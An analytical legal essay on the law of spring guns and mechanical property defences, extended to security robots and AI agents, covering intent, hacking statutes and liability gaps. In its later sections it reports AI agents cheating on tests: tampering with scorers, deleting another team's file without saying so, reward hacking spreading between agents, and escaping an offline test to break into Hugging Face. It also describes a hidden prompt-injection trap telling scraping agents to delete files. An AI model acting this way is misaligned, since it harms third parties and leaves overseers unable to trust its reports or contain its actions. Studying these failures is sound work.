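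An earlier California decision had excused a café owner who hid inside after dark and shot a burglar without warning. The court distinguished that case because someone besides the burglars was on the premises. The awkward result is that an owner who lies in wait may have a better defence than one who stays away, although the owner who is present at least has a chance to see whom he is about to shoot.

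### The strict version in the codes

The California judges took their point about luck from the commentary on a draft of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state criminal law that the Institute first adopted in 1962. The Code lets an owner who is present use deadly force against a burglar who has used or threatened deadly force, or whom he cannot stop by milder means without exposing himself or someone with him to a substantial danger of serious injury. It does not extend this permission to devices. Section 3.06(5) allows a device for protecting property only on three conditions:

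- It is not designed to cause death or serious injury, and the owner does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
- Using it is reasonable in the circumstances as the owner believes them to be.
- People customarily use such a device for that purpose, or the owner takes reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it.

Some states have enacted this almost word for word. Hawaii (*HRS 0703 0306*) and Tennessee (*Use of device to protect property*) both exclude devices that are designed to kill or seriously injure, or that the user knows carry a substantial risk of doing so.

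The strict version may be spreading to civil claims. The section on mechanical devices in a 2020 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* covers only devices that are neither intended nor likely to cause serious bodily harm. It has no exception for an intruder whom the owner could have shot in person.

The table compares the two versions for a spring gun set to protect property.

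| Person shot | If the owner fired in person | Spring gun, equivalence version | Spring gun, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who endangers nobody | No defence | No defence | No defence |
| Burglar who is threatening someone's life | Defence, if nothing milder would have worked | Defence | No defence |
| Harmless person who looks like a dangerous burglar | Defence, if the mistake was reasonable | No defence | No defence |

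### The argument for the rule

The case for limiting an absent owner's force has four premises:

1. The force a device uses is the force of the person who set it.
2. Protecting property alone never justifies deadly force.
3. In other cases, whether deadly force is justified depends on the facts when the gun fires.
4. The person who set the gun does not know those facts.

The first two are enough for the result in *Katko*. The strict version also needs the other two, because it forbids a deadly device even when the intruder turns out to be dangerous.

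Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court stated the first premise in a passage quoted in *Katko*, where he reasoned that someone who sets such a trap foresees an intruder and arranges to hurt him, which makes the injury "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". The main rival view is Mr Justice Holroyd's, that a trespasser who knows about the guns shoots himself. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, reply that the trespasser is only braving a danger he hopes to avoid. If an owner shouts "one more step and I'll shoot", the trespasser who takes the step may hope that the owner relents, just as the nut-gatherer in *Ilott v Wilkes* hoped to miss the wire, but neither has agreed to be shot. Even the judges who decided that case accepted that announcing an intention to shoot gives an owner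 no right to shoot.

The word "never" in the second premise is slightly too strong. Some courts have let a householder use deadly force to avoid being thrown out of his home, and a few jurisdictions have gone further. Texas law has long allowed killing to prevent theft at night, under certain conditions. In a case before the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1903), a farmer set a spring gun every night to protect his melons and took it in every morning. He had told some of his neighbours about it, but not the man it shot. As Bohlen and Burns describe the law, a farmer who uses a spring gun takes the risk that it will shoot someone who is not a thief. So even where the law allowed killing to protect property, the farmer could still be liable because he did not know who was in the melon patch.

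An owner must normally tell an intruder to leave before using force, and may use no more than he needs. Force that may have been lawful against a burglar can become unlawful within seconds if he drops his crowbar and runs. The owner's state of mind also matters. In *State v. Green* (1921), where a spring gun in an unoccupied South Carolina house had killed an intruder, the court pointed out that a person who shoots in self-defence must show that he believed he was in danger and that the circumstances would have alarmed a reasonable person.

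Bohlen and Burns argue that this second requirement protects harmless people. An owner who is present may recognise a suspicious figure as a neighbour, even if a reasonable person could have missed it. An absent owner has no belief about this particular visitor, so he cannot claim an honest mistake.

The fourth premise is easy to accept for a spring gun wired to a doorknob. The American cases listed in *Katko* include one in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe-repair shop in Virginia, and another in which the victim was a boy at the window of a chili stand. The shopkeepers had guessed who would come, and with a spring gun they had no chance to correct the guess.

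### Why barbed wire is different

Bohlen and Burns doubted that Burrough's maxim, that nobody may do indirectly what he may not do directly, was really a principle of the common law, because it would seem to make barbed wire unlawful. A landowner who found a man taking a short cut across his field could not scratch him with a nail. Yet they found no English or American case that made an owner pay a trespasser for injuries from an ordinary barrier of this kind. When a man hurt himself on barbed wire in Massachusetts, Holmes, then a judge of that state, saw in the wire only an intention to make the fence harder to cross.

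Barbed wire and spikes are allowed partly because they do little harm. A scratched hand is only slightly worse than what the owner could lawfully have done by pushing the man back over the boundary. Nobody can patrol every yard of a large property, so some barrier is necessary. Trespassers can also see the wire and spikes by day, and at night they know that fences often have them. These barriers mostly deter people from climbing, whereas a hidden spring gun has no effect until someone is already there.

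The same reasoning covers people who were not trespassing. In a Pennsylvania case of 1890, a pedestrian slipped on an icy pavement, put out a hand and impaled it on a spiked railing. The owner did not have to pay, because the railing guarded a sunken area beside the pavement, its points kept "mischievous boys" from climbing over, and such an accident was very unlikely. But courts made owners pay for cattle that got tangled in loose, badly strung wire, because a properly built fence would have kept animals out with less danger.

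Under the first Restatement, as the Supreme Court of Iowa quotes it, an owner cannot acquire a right to use a deadly device by giving notice of it. But notice may determine whether an unusual but mild device, such as a tripwire that sets off a loud bang, is lawful.

For harm short of serious injury, the legal test is whether the device was reasonable, given the harm it might do and the difficulty of guarding the place some other way. This test does not limit an absent owner to exactly what he could do in person.

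### Posner's alternative

Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal judge, wanted to use that sort of balancing for deadly devices too. In *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (1971), he complained that the Restatement's drafters had given no reason for refusing owners a broader privilege to use deadly force. He thought a flat ban and a general permission were both too crude, and proposed asking whether the force was reasonable. A court would consider factors such as the value of the property, the cost of protecting it by other means, the help available from the police and whether the owner had given a warning. He saw *Bird v Holbrook* as a conflict between two useful activities, growing tulips and keeping peafowl, and looked for the rule that would maximize their combined value, minus the costs of protection and injury.

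Suppose a spring gun would save the owner of a remote workshop $2,000 a year in thefts, and an innocent person's lost leg counts as a $500,000 cost. If the gun has a one in 1,000 chance each year of maiming an innocent visitor, the expected cost is $500 a year and the gun looks worthwhile. If the chance is one in 100, the expected cost is $5,000, which is more than the gun saves. Counting injuries to thieves would make the gun look worse. The result depends on a probability that the owner can hardly estimate and has a motive to underestimate, because he would keep the savings without suffering the injury.

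Posner could answer that an owner who must pay damages if the gun was unreasonable has a reason to estimate carefully. That incentive is weaker if he cannot afford the damages. The answer also assumes that money can measure both life and property. Bohlen and Burns thought that society's interest in life and limb differed from its interest in property in kind as well as degree. But their reason, that a country needs fit "fighting men and workers", sounds rather economic.

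Courts can apply a reasonableness test. In a 1951 Ohio case, two sticks of dynamite that a warehouse owner had buried under a doorway seriously injured a thief. The state's supreme court held that a jury should decide whether the trap was reasonable and necessary force. The disadvantage of this test is that an owner learns whether a trap was lawful only after it has gone off. Negligence law has the same disadvantage, but it mostly deals with people who were trying not to hurt anyone.

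The Brineys would probably have lost under Posner's test as well. Katko was charged with stealing property worth less than $20, the Brineys gave no warning about the gun, and they could have moved anything they cared about to their own home. The choice between the tests matters more for an owner who has valuable property that cannot be moved, cannot afford a guard and has no police nearby.

### The isolated owner

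An absent owner whose property is repeatedly broken into has a real grievance. Ten years of boards and signs had not kept people out of the Brineys' farmhouse, and the law still required them to put up with the next break-in or find some milder protection. But an owner who is present has no right to kill a thief either, even far from the police. A frail shopkeeper who watches a strong young man walk out with the till has to let him go if shooting is the only way to stop him. Allowing the Brineys to do more with their shotgun would have given them a greater right to use force because they were away.

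Less violent ways to protect property have also improved since 1967. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) describes a security robot that patrols by itself, sends instant alerts and collects evidence. In the manufacturer's video, a hooded man peering through windows runs away when two of the robots approach. The video is an advertisement, so it is poor evidence of how well the robots deter burglars. Still, an owner who can see a break-in on a phone and call the police has less need of a gun than one who discovers it weeks later.

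### The burglar who did threaten life

The strict version is hardest to defend when the intruder really was dangerous. Suppose a man breaks into an occupied house at night intending to kill the family, and a spring gun in the hall shoots him first. The equivalence version gives the householder a defence. The reasoning in *Ceballos* would deny the householder that defence in a criminal court, even though he could lawfully have fired the same shot himself.

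Compensation and punishment arguably call for different answers. In a civil claim, the court has to decide whether this intruder deserves money from the family he came to kill, and it can fairly consider what he was doing. The criminal law also has to make clear to householders in advance, before anyone knows who will come, what they may set up in the hall. A ban does that more clearly than a rule that depends on who enters. The Supreme Court of California confined its refusal to criminal law, "whatever may be thought in torts".

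Bohlen and Burns went further on behalf of the householder. A gun set in a house once everyone who belongs there is in bed is much less likely to hit an innocent person than one left in a wood. They suggested treating the householder like someone who fires carefully at a murderous attacker and hits a passer-by who suddenly appears. Such a shooter is liable only if he should have realised that the shot put others at undue risk. They admitted that no court had decided this, but Parliament had accepted something similar in 1827, when it exempted devices set inside a house at night.

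The comparison with a stray bullet is weaker than it looks, because a man who shoots at an attacker knows he is under attack and has no time to find another way out. The householder who sets the gun at bedtime doesn't know whether anyone will come, or who it will be, and he has all evening to think of an alternative. His daughter may come home a day early, or a firefighter may break down the door. If he connected the wire to a bell instead of a trigger, the bell would wake him and he could look before deciding whether to shoot.

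## Whether that limit still holds when the machine can judge for itself

A householder wires his door to a bell so that he can check who has come in, which the bell can't do. Suppose he instead buys a gun with a camera and software that recognises his daughter, distinguishes a firefighter's helmet from a burglar's hood, and fires only at an intruder who is attacking someone. Judges and legislators turned against spring guns partly because a tripwire could make none of these distinctions.

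The existing rules don't depend on how well a device can tell people apart. Section 31 of the 1861 Act bans a deadly engine in a warehouse but exempts one inside a house at night, regardless of how sophisticated it is. For American civil claims, the American Law Institute's 2020 draft *Defense of Actor's Interest in Possession of Land and Personal Property* covers only devices unlikely to do serious harm, and makes no exception for one with good judgement. The Institute's members approved a later draft in 2021. Lawyers may cite that draft as the Institute's position until the official text appears, but courts don't have to follow it.

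The equivalence version of the present-owner rule needs no exception for a gun that can distinguish between targets, because such a gun would shoot only people the owner could lawfully have shot himself.

That is the settled part. Whether the strict ban should give way to a better machine is a matter of argument, and the answer depends on what the ban was for:

- **Discrimination.** The ban was a response to devices that could not tell one person from another, so it lapses once a machine does this as well as an attentive person.
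- **Accountability.** Serious force needs a judgement by someone who can be called to account for it, so nobody can hand that judgement to a machine.
- **Cost of error.** What matters is how much harm the mistakes do, including one mistake repeated across many copies of the same machine.

### A machine that can tell who is there

Bohlen and Burns argued in 1926 that a device cannot tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose the right amount of force or give a warning just before using it. They noted that even a watchdog recognises only the most frequent visitors. A robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and several force settings could in principle do all three things. A frightened man with a gun in a dark hall also makes mistakes, so if the robot did them as well as a person, banning it might lead to more deaths.

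Some people defended spring guns even though the guns could not judge whom to shoot. According to *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*, part of a criminal-law text, they argued that a resident who may use deadly force to protect himself at home should be able to do so either personally or through his "agent", the gun. They added that an elderly or infirm resident might need the gun most. The text objects that innocent people may die needlessly, but this objection becomes weaker as the machine's judgment improves.

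But even a perfect machine would make little difference to most owners. Meyerowitz examined *Katko v. Briney* to ask whether an owner could use a security robot to injure or kill thieves. Under *Katko*, the owner can't do this merely to protect property, even with a better camera. A flawless robot in the Brineys' bedroom would have recognized that Katko was stealing fruit jars and would not have shot him. An intruder in an empty building seldom threatens anyone's life, so a gun that judged correctly would hardly ever fire. It would be useful mainly in occupied houses, where there is usually a person who can make the judgment.

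An absent owner also cannot plead an honest mistake, though a householder who shoots a man holding a realistic toy pistol may. Even under the equivalence version, then, a reasonable mistake that would protect a person who was present does not protect the owner when a machine makes it. A court could treat the machine's reasonable mistake as the owner's, but that would extend the old cases.

### What tests of AI judgement have measured

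Recognising people is only part of judgement. A machine also has to keep to its limits when breaking them would help it finish a job. A wire never posed this problem, but a robot whose job is to keep people out of a yard could.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was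 still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a deployer who picks a model without looking at such results takes an avoidable risk. Small differences mean less, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

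None of this measures how well a model would decide whether to use force. A model that never tampers with a scorer could still mistake a broom for a rifle. Good judgement in one respect also doesn't guarantee it in another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models cheated more than the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they were reading.

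*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the inference stated in its title. Faisal gives it some support by citing Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But the tracker's cheating rates don't measure how often models use force wrongfully.

A second study suggests that testing a machine in isolation may not be enough. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

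When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread, but they worked much better before a cheat had been accepted into the record than afterwards.

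The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem in which nobody could get hurt.

The results are a reason to test a fleet of guard robots together. If the robots share a log that records one robot's unjustified use of force as "incident resolved", the others might treat that as permission to do the same. This is a guess based on programming tasks, but a buyer could check it before putting the robots in a yard.

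### Someone who can answer for the decision

In July 2016, Dallas police ended a standoff with Micah Johnson, who had shot five officers dead, by detonating a pound of plastic explosive attached to a bomb-disposal robot. *Policing Police Robots* says this was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. A person controlled the robot remotely, so *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards* likens it to a handgun in an officer's hand. FindLaw explains that the constitutional test, for a robot as for a gun or a fist, is whether the suspect posed an imminent threat and the officer's decision to use deadly force was warranted.

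That test assumes an officer made a decision. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, calls the use of force by fully autonomous police robots "an entirely separate issue". A person who shoots in self-defence can explain what he saw and why he was afraid, and a jury can decide whether to believe him. If a machine shoots, its owner can explain why he bought it and an engineer can explain how it works, but neither made a judgement about the person it shot.

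This argument goes too far as an account of existing law. Gilliam's spring gun killed Payne without anyone judging him, yet the jury acquitted Gilliam. Barbed wire is also lawful, though it involves no judgement about anyone. The argument works better as a reason to adopt the strict version for serious force.

A machine's video and logs may also be more reliable evidence than a frightened man's memory, and its owner could still pay damages. But the dead man's family would have no one who thought it necessary to kill him and can be made to defend that view. If they are owed such a person, making the machine more accurate cannot provide one. This objection is strong when the machine kills, but much weaker when it causes only brief pain, such as ten minutes of stinging eyes.

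Adding a remote guard who watches forty screens and has two seconds to press "allow" provides somebody to blame, but little judgement.

### The same mistake in ten thousand places

A spring gun endangers people only where it is set, but the same software can endanger people at many sites. Suppose that 10,000 security robots run the same software and each meets two harmless people a night, such as couriers or neighbours, for a total of 7.3 million encounters a year. If the software wrongly uses force once in every 100,000 encounters, it will hurt 73 innocent people a year. That might be tolerable if the robots used a mild irritant, but not if they used guns, even though each owner could truthfully say that his own robot was very unlikely to shoot anyone by mistake.

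Robots running the same software also make the same mistakes. If the software takes a firefighter's breathing mask for a burglar's disguise, a night of large fires could expose the flaw in dozens of places at once. Human guards don't all make the same mistake. But a single update can correct 10,000 robots much faster than anyone could retrain 10,000 guards.

Of the three explanations, the harm done by errors fits the existing rules best. It explains why barbed wire is lawful and a spring gun in a wood is not, and why Parliament tolerated guns inside houses at night, when few innocent people would be walking about. On this view, discrimination matters because it reduces the number of errors, but the harm done by each error matters too.

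This argument would in principle allow a lethal machine that was accurate enough, but somebody would have to know the machine's error rate before it had shot many people. As with Posner's balancing test, the person making the estimate would often be the one who wanted to use it. That is a good practical reason to keep the ban on lethal devices, even for someone who rejects the argument about accountability.

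It also matters who pays for the errors that remain. Under the draft Restatement, for which Cardi was an associate reporter, a bystander accidentally hurt by someone lawfully using force to make an arrest or stop a crime can recover damages only if that person was negligent. This may be acceptable for a rare accident in a struggle, but it is harder to defend when a company can predict that its robots will hurt about 73 people in the coming year.

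### The rule for agents that use no force

Most AI agents have no body and cannot use physical force. For them, the present-owner rule means that an agent may not do anything its deployer could not lawfully do in person. This is an argument from the spring-gun cases and not an established rule of law, but most of what it forbids, such as having an agent lie to get its deployer a loan, is already unlawful.

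The rule sets only an upper limit. For example, a witness may swear an oath in person but cannot send an agent to swear it for her. The rule also does not determine whether a deployer is guilty of a wrong that his agent committed without being asked. That depends on whose act it was and what the deployer intended.

### A security robot with an irritant spray

Suppose a builder's merchant leaves a robot in its yard overnight to spray intruders with a chemical that stings their eyes. In England, the rule settles the case because the merchant could not lawfully stand in the yard with the spray himself. The Firearms Act 1968 prohibits possessing, without official authority, a weapon designed to discharge a noxious liquid or gas.

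In the many American states that allow people to carry such sprays, the American Law Institute's draft sets four conditions for a device. The type of device must be reasonably necessary to protect the property, and using it must be proportionate to the property's value. Its use must be customary, or the owner must take reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it. It must not be intended or likely to cause serious bodily harm. The merchant might fail the first condition if floodlights and a call to the police would be enough, and the last if the robot sprays people on top of a wall.

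Under the same draft, a human guard must also ask the intruder to leave, unless asking would be useless, dangerous or too slow to prevent substantial harm, and he must reasonably believe that only force will work. The section on devices mentions neither duty, presumably because a tripwire cannot ask anyone to leave. A robot with a loudspeaker can, so there is a good argument for holding it to the guard's standard. A guard could not lawfully spray a boy who is already climbing back over the fence, for example, but a robot might.

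If the robot sprays a courier by mistake, he will probably sue for negligence. A heading in the commentary to a 2019 American Law Institute draft places most harm from mechanical devices under negligence. The courier may also knock the robot over. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, treat it as obvious in most cases that people can use force against a robot that is physically attacking them.

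### An agent that hits back at a hacker

A company's AI agent detects someone copying its customer files, traces the connection to a computer abroad and wipes that computer's disk. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States make it a crime to damage another person's computer intentionally without authority. Neither has an exception for private victims who retaliate. The company's engineer could not lawfully wipe the disk, so under the rule the agent clearly may not either. It may block the connection, lock the stolen account and keep a record, because the engineer could do all of these inside the company's network.

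The argument for allowing retaliation is that the police can do little about a hacker in another country. Open Casebook, which covers spring guns and self-help against spam in the same section of a torts textbook, asks how far weak enforcement should allow people to act for themselves. But hackers often work through hijacked computers, so the agent may wipe the disk of someone in the same position as the firefighter at the door, such as a dentist who doesn't know that anyone else is using her machine.

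Telling the agent to stay inside the network is not enough. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures for cheating in cyber tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

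These were tests, but agents have also reached real targets. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A deployer who wants to keep an agent inside a network should therefore block its way out as well as tell it not to leave.

### An agent that disables a debtor's car

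A lender's agent finds that a borrower has missed two payments and sends a signal that stops her car from starting. The rule only partly settles this case, because what the lender could lawfully do in person depends on the contract and local law. American lenders can generally repossess a car after a default without going to court, as long as they do not breach the peace. In England, once a customer has paid a third of the price of a car on hire purchase, the lender needs a court order to take it back without her consent. It is less clear whether disabling a car counts as taking it back.

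If the borrower had paid and the agent misread the account, the mistake probably won't excuse the lender. Under *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 100*, even a reasonable mistake does not entitle someone to use force to retake goods, unless the other person caused the mistake. In self-defence, by contrast, a reasonable mistake can be an excuse. The section does not apply directly to a remote signal, which involves no force against the borrower. But the reason for it probably does apply, because a lender, unlike someone under attack, can usually wait a day and check.

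Acting remotely also removes a safeguard. When a repossession agent comes for a car in the United States, the borrower can come out and object, and the repossession agent usually then has to leave and go to court. He can also see whether there is a child in the back seat. When a signal is sent at 3 a.m. instead, the borrower has no chance to object, and the lender doesn't learn where she needs to drive. The AI agent has exceeded the limit if "in person" means standing beside the car with the borrower there, but it may not have if the phrase means only that the lender had a right to the car. The spring-gun cases favour the stricter meaning, because the judges in *Ceballos* worried about what an absent owner had no chance to notice.

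### A hidden trap for scraping agents

A website owner who is tired of scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, might set a trap that people never see but an AI agent will read. One kind leads the agent through endless pages of computer-generated nonsense. Another contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files.

A website owner could not lawfully go into a stranger's office and delete her files, and setting a trap that tricks her agent into deleting them is no better. The law on damaging computers probably leads to the same result. A public notice forbidding scraping would not change this. The trap also works the same way on a company copying the whole site as on an agent reading one page aloud to a blind user.

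The maze is more like barbed wire. An owner may publish any amount of nonsense on his own site, and a scraper usually loses at most time and computing costs. Open Casebook raises the possibility of a trap that catches only people who are "manifestly in a place where they have no permission to be". A site owner can get close to this by listing the maze in robots.txt, a file of pages that automated visitors should avoid. Well-behaved agents will then stay out. If an agent enters anyway and runs up a $4,000 bill overnight, the rule does not settle whether its deployer can recover the money, since the maze has no obvious equivalent when an owner deals with a visitor in person.

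### Lawful acts, a thousand at a time

The rule applies to each act separately, but some harms arise only from many acts combined. Anyone may open a web page, but an agent that opens the same page a million times in an hour can knock the site offline. Computer-misuse law may cover that if the deployer intended it. Other cumulative harms are harder to fit into an existing legal wrong.

Suppose a man asks his agent to make sure he can eat wherever he likes on Saturday. The agent reserves a table at each of the 200 restaurants in his city that take free bookings, then cancels 199 of them at six o'clock, as every restaurant's cancellation policy allows. He could lawfully have made and cancelled any of these bookings himself. He would never have made all 200, because it would have taken days on the telephone. Restaurants could offer free cancellation because customers would not spend their time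 that way.

Comparing what the agent did with what its deployer could have done in person does not help the restaurants, since he was allowed to do everything it did. If 5,000 other people give their agents the same task, the restaurants will be fully booked all week and half empty on Saturday night. Any claim would have to rest on what the deployers should have expected when so many agents did the same thing.

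## Whose act it is, and what intent the law requires

The present-owner rule limits the force a device may use, but it assumes that the owner is the one using that force. Courts readily accepted that assumption for spring guns. Edward Briney was not in the farmhouse when his shotgun hit Marvin Katko, yet nobody suggested that the shotgun had acted by itself. It is harder to attribute an AI agent's act to its deployer because the agent chooses its own steps, and the deployer can truthfully say that he neither took those steps nor wanted them.

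### How to commit battery while asleep

Battery requires an act, an intention and a contact, but the contact can come much later than the other two. When an owner sets a spring gun, the act is loading the shell, aiming the barrel and tying the wire. He must have the intention at that moment, but the gun may go off weeks later while he is asleep miles away. If he changes his mind on the way home but leaves the gun in place, he is still liable, like a man who drops a brick from a bridge and regrets it before it lands.

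The owner of a spring gun can intend harm without knowing whom the gun will hit. In *Talmage v. Smith*, a Michigan case of 1894, a man threw a stick at a boy on his shed, hit a different boy in the eye and had to pay. Lawyers call this transferred intent. A court hardly needs the doctrine for a spring gun, because the owner means from the start to shoot whoever opens the door.

Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement, a person intends a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Its commentary limits the second kind of intent to cases where the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group in one place. Otherwise, a company that builds a long tunnel, knowing from statistics that somebody will probably die building it, would intend that death. A spring gun falls within this limit because anyone it hits will be standing at one door.

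### What the Brineys meant to do

Justice Larson, who dissented in *Katko*, thought the majority had assumed that the Brineys intended to shoot an intruder. Both testified that they had set the gun to scare people away, and Edward thought that with the barrel lowered it would only scare them. Larson accepted that a jury might disbelieve the Brineys, but he objected that the trial judge had never clearly told the jurors to decide what they had intended. One instruction referred to wilfully injuring trespassers and then to devices that would "likely" injure them, so a juror could have concluded that the Brineys were liable whatever their intent.

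Katko had claimed that the trap was set to hurt people, not that it was set carelessly, so Larson would have sent the case back for a jury to decide what the Brineys intended. In his view, an owner who meant only to frighten an intruder "or sting him a bit" would owe nothing on a claim like Katko's, though the owner might be liable for negligence.

Larson had a fair point about the instructions, but the evidence for his account of the Brineys' purpose is weak. Edward never explained why he used a loaded shell when a blank would have made much the same noise. He also admitted keeping the gun secret to preserve surprise, so it could not frighten anyone until it fired. The majority in the Supreme Court of Iowa noted that the jury had found malice and reckless disregard when it awarded punitive damages, and that the evidence supported this. This only partly answers Larson, because jurors can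 find someone reckless without deciding that he meant to hit anyone.

For battery, it is also enough to intend a harmful or offensive contact; Larson wanted proof of an intent to kill or seriously injure. Stinging a man with shotgun pellets is such a contact. If the Brineys knew that the pellets would hit whoever opened the door, they intended the contact, even if they hoped he would be more frightened than hurt. Whether an owner has a privilege to sting a burglar is a separate question.

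The dissent fits people who deploy AI agents much better than it fit the Brineys, because a deployer who says he never meant to harm anyone is usually telling the truth.

### Hacking with no hacker

The Morris worm is the closest thing to a spring gun in the history of computing, because Robert Morris built it to enter other people's computers without knowing whose they would be. Morris, a graduate student, released the program in 1988, and it spread from one computer to the next by guessing passwords and exploiting bugs. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled parts of the early internet. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law. The appeal court upheld the verdict in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the prosecution did not have to prove that he intended the damage.

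Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recalls the Morris case because people have asked why OpenAI is in a different position. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, looking for information they needed for a task. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But no employee carried out the attack, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face's computers, whereas Morris designed his worm to break into other people's.

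According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information, to gain access with intent to defraud, or to knowingly send code that intentionally causes damage. A victim who sues for compensation under the Act must also prove the required state of mind, because the Act allows suits only over violations of it.

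Under Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". A deployer's conduct is usually over once he has started the agent and left it running. At that point the agent has not broken into anything, and he may have no idea that it will. The British Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap, because even its offence of recklessly impairing a computer applies only to someone who knows his act is unauthorised.

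Lawyers disagree about whether repeated incidents change this. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for these hacks. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. That seems too quick, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that a particular agent will do so on a particular occasion. A haulage firm knows that some of its lorries will crash, but it does not crash them intentionally. Kajunju's argument is stronger against a company that repeats a test without fixing a security hole through which its agents have escaped twice.

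### Which person did it

A federal appeals court has ruled that an AI assistant cannot be the one who accesses a computer under the CFAA, the federal hacking law. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping assistant that visited Amazon's website for its users after Amazon had told Perplexity that it was not welcome. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted an injunction against Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges read this to mean a person. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court took that person to be the user who had given the assistant its task, not Perplexity.

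The ruling concerned only Amazon's chances of winning, and it may not apply broadly. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the court observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it depends on directions from the user and from Perplexity's servers. An agent that works through the night on a vague goal gets much less direction. Even if the user is the one who accessed the computer, a court must still decide whether she did so intentionally, and in most cases she did not.

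Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He is probably right about hacking offences that require intent, but the claim would be too strong if it covered all liability, since negligence does not require intent. The gap affects civil claims too, because fraud and interference with another person's goods generally require intent. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, the kind of harm agents are most likely to cause.

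Congress has bills to consider, including one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Legal scholars have also proposed ways to fill the gap, mostly by adapting existing legal ideas.

### The agent as an innocent instrument

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need any and put the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she was not there and the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned. The law treats a person who commits a crime through someone blameless, called an innocent agent, as having committed it personally.

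AI agents would fit this role well. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that software cannot have a guilty mind, and considers agents that hire people online for errands that turn out to be part of a crime. The hired person's guilt would depend on what he knew. If the user planned the crime, the doctrine makes her liable however many innocent helpers, human or artificial, were involved.

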